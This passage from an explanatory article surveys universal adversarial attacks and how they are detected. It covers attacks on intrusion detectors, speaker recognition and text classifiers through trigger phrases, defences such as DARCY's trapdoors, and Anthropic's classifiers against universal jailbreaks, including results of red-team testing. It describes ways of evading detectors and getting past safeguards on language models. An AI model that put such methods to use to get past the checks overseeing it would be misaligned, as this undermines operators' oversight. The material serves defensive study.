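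Suppose ε is 10 and a three-pixel image differs from the average dog by (12, −4, 8) and from the average cat by (−23, 6, 18). An attack could account for all but (2, 0, 0) of the difference from the dog and all but (−13, 0, 8) of the difference from the cat. The squares of what remains sum to 4 for the dog and 233 for the cat, so the test returns "dog".

For two classes, researchers also know the minimax test, which has the lowest possible error under the worst attack. It ignores pixels where the classes differ so little that an attacker could reverse the evidence. Puranik and colleagues show that their own test approaches the minimax test's performance as the number of pixels grows. In simulations, their test balanced accuracy and robustness better than the minimax test when the attack was weaker than the maximum.

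Their analysis also shows that universality need not handicap an attacker. In the two-class model, the worst attack on a class moves every pixel by ε towards the other class. This pattern is the same for every image in the class, even if the attacker can see the noise in each one. An attacker who wants errors on only one class therefore loses nothing by using a fixed pattern. The worst attacks on the two classes are opposite patterns, so no single pattern is the worst attack on both. Deep networks are not this simple, but the model shows that the large gap between per-input and universal attacks in the four-image example is not inevitable.

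The same approach suggests why a detector should pool images. If pixels in clean images have a standard deviation of 50, a single clean image differs from its average by more than 10 at about 84% of pixels. The best estimate of the perturbation is then at its limit at those pixels, even if nobody has attacked. Averaging the differences over many independent images reduces this noise but leaves a universal perturbation unchanged.

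## Universal attacks on network traffic, speech and text

Reusing a perturbation on images means adding the same numbers to the same pixels, but this definition doesn't apply directly to other inputs. A network traffic classifier receives a list of measurements, some of which can be calculated from others, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. An attacker can add the same sound to any speech, but the sound may start at a different point in the sentence each time. Words are not numbers, so an attacker usually reuses a phrase against a text classifier.

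### What an attacker can change in network traffic

An intrusion-detection system monitors connections in a computer network and classifies each as benign or malicious. It often works from a summary of the connection, called a flow, with features such as its duration and number of packets. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed universal perturbations for a system that uses 76 features. They divide the features into three groups:

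- The attacker can change five directly: the number of packets and total bytes in each direction, and the duration of the flow.
- Another eight follow from these five, such as packets per second and average packet size, and have to be recalculated.
- The remaining 63 stay fixed.

The following hypothetical example adds 5 packets and 500 bytes to the forward direction of two flows and leaves their durations unchanged.

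| Forward direction | Flow A before | Flow A after | Flow B before | Flow B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 15 | 100 | 105 |
| Bytes | 1,000 | 1,500 | 50,000 | 50,500 |
| Duration | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Packets per second | 10 | 15 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Average packet size | 100 | 100 | 500 | 481 |

The perturbation is the same across inputs in the features the attacker controls but varies in the features that depend on them. A correlation test could therefore look for a fixed pattern in only five of the 76 features.

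The perturbation budget is also harder to interpret than for images, because an operator might notice a change even if it is small relative to the feature's range. The researchers rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and allow changes of up to 0.04. If the largest flow in the data had 100,000 packets, a change of 0.03 would add 3,000 packets, which would be conspicuous in a flow that normally has ten.

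### Attacks on intrusion detectors

The system that Zhang and colleagues tested was 99.78% accurate without an attack. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the system and wanted malicious flows labelled benign. Their basic universal perturbation made the system miss about 40% of malicious flows with a budget of 0.04, and an improved version made it miss about 90% with a budget of 0.03. Overall accuracy was still about 65%, but only because 62% of the test flows were benign.

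Two standard per-input attacks reached only about 40% under the same constraints. The best per-input attack is always at least as successful as the best universal one, so these two were evidently far from the best possible, and their result doesn't mean that universality helps the attacker.

The improved perturbation maximises the correlation between the network's response to the perturbation alone and its response to the perturbed flow. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* used the same measure to show that universal perturbations dominate images. The correlation reached 0.82, up from about 0.6 for the basic version. Perturbations designed to raise activations throughout the network were less successful, letting about 75% of malicious flows evade detection. The most successful perturbation was therefore not the one designed to cause the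 strongest activations, which HyperNeuron looks for.

*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, uses the same feature groups but limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. With a limit of 0.09, the attack made the system miss 72% of malicious flows. On two other traffic collections, the system missed about 43% and 78%. Perturbations computed for one model often worked on others. Concentrating the change on the three most influential features gave the best results overall.

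Neither study tested a detector for the perturbation. In principle, a pattern confined to five features should be easier to estimate from many flows than one spread over 150,528 pixel values. But detecting the perturbation is hard to separate from detecting the intrusion itself, because a malicious flow differs from benign traffic even before it is perturbed, and an operator has few examples of the attacker's traffic without the perturbation. Image detectors don't face this problem, since a perturbed photograph differs from a clean one only by the perturbation.

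### Checking whether the features agree

A simple test for crude attacks is to check whether a record's features are consistent with each other. If a record gives 15 packets in one second but a rate of 10 packets per second, it has been altered. Nishad and colleagues argue that perturbations that violate such relations are implausible or easy to detect. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the label and satisfies every constraint. The table gives success rates on unseen inputs for the original universal algorithm, an earlier method that handles only linear constraints, and their own method.

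| Data | Original algorithm | Linear constraints | Nishad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 4.4% | 10.3% | 58.3% |
| Medical devices | 0.0% | 35.1% | 75.4% |
| Water treatment | 0.0% | 10.7% | 49.6% |
| Water distribution | 0.0% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

These experiments started from normal inputs, so a successful attack on the intrusion data causes a false alarm, not a missed intrusion. An attacker could use one to flood operators with alarms. Using one perturbation for all inputs limited the attack here. Separate perturbations for each input, with the same budget and a similar number of steps, succeeded on 94.4% of the intrusion data.

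The original algorithm's low success rates don't show how often a consistency check would catch its perturbations, because a perturbation could also fail by not changing the label. The new method's high rates are more informative. Every successful perturbation satisfies the constraints by design, so a detector that checked only those constraints would miss all of them.

When the relations are unknown, Nishad and colleagues learn them from data by looking for a weighted sum of the features that stays near zero in normal operation. For the water-treatment plant, this sum averaged 0.0098 on normal test readings and 0.1687 on anomalous ones, which suggests that it could help detect tampering. It was much less informative for network intrusion, where the averages were 0.0036 and 0.0055. They accept inputs up to one standard deviation above the normal average. If the sums followed a Gaussian distribution,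 a detector with that limit would flag about 16% of normal readings.

Consistency checks are also more useful for sensor readings than for network flow features. An intrusion-detection system usually calculates flow features from the packets it receives, so an attacker who controls only the packets can't make the packet rate disagree with the packet count. In a water plant, however, someone who tampers with one sensor can make its readings disagree with those of the other sensors.

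### Sub-millisecond budgets

Some networks leave very little time for detection. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) surveys security for future mobile networks that would connect vehicles, industrial robots and surgical equipment. It gives detection times of less than 1 ms on the device itself, 1 to 10 ms on a computer near the base station and 80 to 120 ms in the cloud. Connections for vehicles or remote surgery may allow only 1 to 10 ms in total, so a cloud detector would respond too late. For safety-critical connections, the survey proposes applying the limit to the 99th percentile of latency.

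A check for universal perturbations would also have to fit within these budgets for detecting attacks on the network. The classifier attacked in 2025 has four layers of 64 units and needs about 17,000 multiplications per flow, compared with roughly 4 billion per image for ResNet50. Computing a z-score for each of the classifier's 256 units should add very little computation.

A detector that uses a flow's total duration must wait for the flow to end, so it cannot respond to a two-second flow within a millisecond of the first packet. To respond that quickly, it would have to use partial flows or other signals, and the published attacks don't show how well a perturbation of complete flows would work on those inputs. False alarms are also a risk, and Hussain and colleagues point out that stopping legitimate control traffic can do more harm than missing an attack.

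### Speech

A universal perturbation for speech is a sound that an attacker can play over whatever someone is saying. In *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020), Xie, Shi and colleagues computed such sounds to make a system mistake any enrolled speaker for a chosen one. They report a success rate above 90% on recordings of 109 English speakers. Because the sound was computed in advance, launching the attack was about 100 times faster than with methods that compute a new perturbation for each input. They also modelled the distortion that a room adds between a loudspeaker and a microphone.

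A known sound is harder to detect than a known image pattern because its starting time is unknown. At 16,000 samples a second, there are 16,000 possible starting points within one second, and a correlation detector has to test all of them and keep the highest score. If the scores were independent, holding the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1% would raise the threshold from 3.09 to about 5.3 standard deviations. For a one-second sound with 5% of the amplitude of the speech, the simple model with independent samples gives a separation of 0.05 × √16,000 = 6.3 standard deviations. The detection rate would then fall from 99.9% with a known starting point to about 85% with an unknown one. Echoes would reduce it further by changing the sound.

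*WaveGuard* (2021) describes a detector for speech recognition that doesn't need to know the adversarial sound. Like feature squeezing, it compares the system's outputs before and after altering the input. The system transcribes a recording, alters it in a way that should preserve the speech, and transcribes it again. It then counts the character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other and flags the recording if there are too many. For example, changing "open the door" to "open the drawer" takes 4 changes in 13 characters, or 31%.

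*WaveGuard* tested its detector on a universal perturbation for speech recognition, but not on the speaker-recognition attack described above. That attack may be harder to detect this way, because a sound designed to survive a loudspeaker and a room may also survive the detector's alteration, just as Xu and Singh's robust image patterns survived many transformations. A speaker-recognition system also produces no transcript, so the detector would have to compare identities or confidence scores instead.

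### Trigger phrases and honeypots

For text classifiers, the closest equivalent of a patch is a trigger, a fixed word or phrase that produces the attacker's chosen label when added to almost any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. One test used a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Triggers reduced its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the sentence does follow. A person might notice a trigger because it need not make sense in context, but an automatic moderation system may process the text without anybody reading it.

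Le, Park and Lee (2021), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, built a detector that sets a trap for attackers. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that looks vulnerable and is under observation. DARCY plants decoy weaknesses, called trapdoors, in the classifier:

1. It selects trapdoor words for each label that an attacker might want.
2. It trains the classifier on additional texts that contain these words and carry the corresponding label, so that the words become strong shortcuts to it.
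3. It trains a second network to recognise the internal response that a trapdoor causes.
4. When the system is running, it flags any text that causes this response.

An attacker who searches the classifier for an effective trigger should find a trapdoor, or a phrase that acts like one, because nothing else changes the label so easily. The method resembles a backdoor attack, but the defender plants the backdoor and so knows what to look for. Le and colleagues report detection rates of up to 99% and false-alarm rates below 2% in most cases on four datasets. The classifier's performance on clean text stayed within 1% of its original level. They tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge and found that several trapdoors made the detector more robust.

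DARCY changes which triggers an attacker finds, whereas most other detectors leave the network unchanged and check for traces of an attack. The drawback is that the operator has to retrain the classifier. A trigger computed on a different network might also miss the trapdoors, since that network would have had none to steer the attacker's search.

### Using a universal perturbation as a test

A defender can also compute a universal perturbation and use it to detect other attacks. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, did this for attacks that replace words in a single text. Language models convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings, so it is possible to add a fixed pattern δ to the embeddings even though nobody can add it to the words. The detector classifies each text with and without the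 pattern and flags it if

f(x) ≠ f(x + wδ)

where x now stands for the embeddings and the strength w is 0.5. Word-replacement attacks try to change a text as little as possible, so they often leave it just across the decision boundary. A small push can then change its label again, whereas a clean text is usually farther from the boundary and keeps its label.

Computing δ does not require the classifier's training data. Gao and colleagues start with embeddings of unrelated text and adjust them until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each one. They then look for a single pattern of fixed length that changes most of the predictions. This method suits an operator who has a trained model but not its private training data.

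The detector was tested on three datasets with three attacks on BERT, a widely used language model. Its accuracy at separating clean from attacked texts was between 81.2% and 95.8% when the test included only successful attacks. Accuracy fell to between 77.5% and 92.0% when the test also included failed attacks, which is closer to what an operator would face. The detector had the best accuracy in 15 of 18 comparisons with methods that, unlike it, use training data.

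The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its accuracy and F1 scores allow a rough estimate. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. If half of the film-review sentences in the harder test were clean, the two measures imply false-alarm rates of 16% to 20%, which would be far too high for a service where attacks are rare. The estimate is uncertain because some results for other datasets could not have come from evenly split tests.

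The detector took 3.58 s to process 1,500 film-review sentences, compared with 3.42 s for classification alone and 76.8 s for one competing method. It adds little time because the two classifications can run in parallel. They still require about twice the computation, so a server already at full capacity could handle only about half as many texts.

Gao and colleagues did not test trigger phrases or attackers who knew about the detector. A strong trigger might escape the detector by moving a text so far from the decision boundary that a small push has no effect, which is also how a universal mask can escape feature squeezing.

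### Detectors for language models

A universal jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce disallowed output for many different forbidden requests. An attacker can reuse it, like a universal perturbation, but it doesn't aim to cause misclassification. It also has no perturbation budget and may be a general strategy whose wording changes each time, so a detector can't rely on finding a fixed pattern.

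Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures for deployed detectors of this kind. All the figures below are self-reported. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's input and another that checks the model's answer as the model writes it. The second can stop an answer partway through, so it has to work in real time. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The detectors therefore look for harmful content and do not need examples of every jailbreak.

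*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It uses a cascade whose first stage relies partly on the model's internal activations. A false alarm in that stage doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

| Anthropic's figures | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Added computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |
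| Expert testing | over 3,000 hours, on an earlier prototype | over 1,700 hours |

The refusal figures are not quite comparable, because 0.38% is an increase and 0.05% is a rate. The increase was measured on only 5,000 conversations, of which 0.38% is 19, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. On a million harmless exchanges, rates of 0.38% and 0.05% would mean 3,800 and 500 refusals.

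In the first round of testing, no participant found a single jailbreak that obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then tested an improved, more practical version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, and the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a public challenge to defeat this version in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

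Anthropic reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing the 2026 system. This counts as an adaptive test because the testers were trying to get past the detector.
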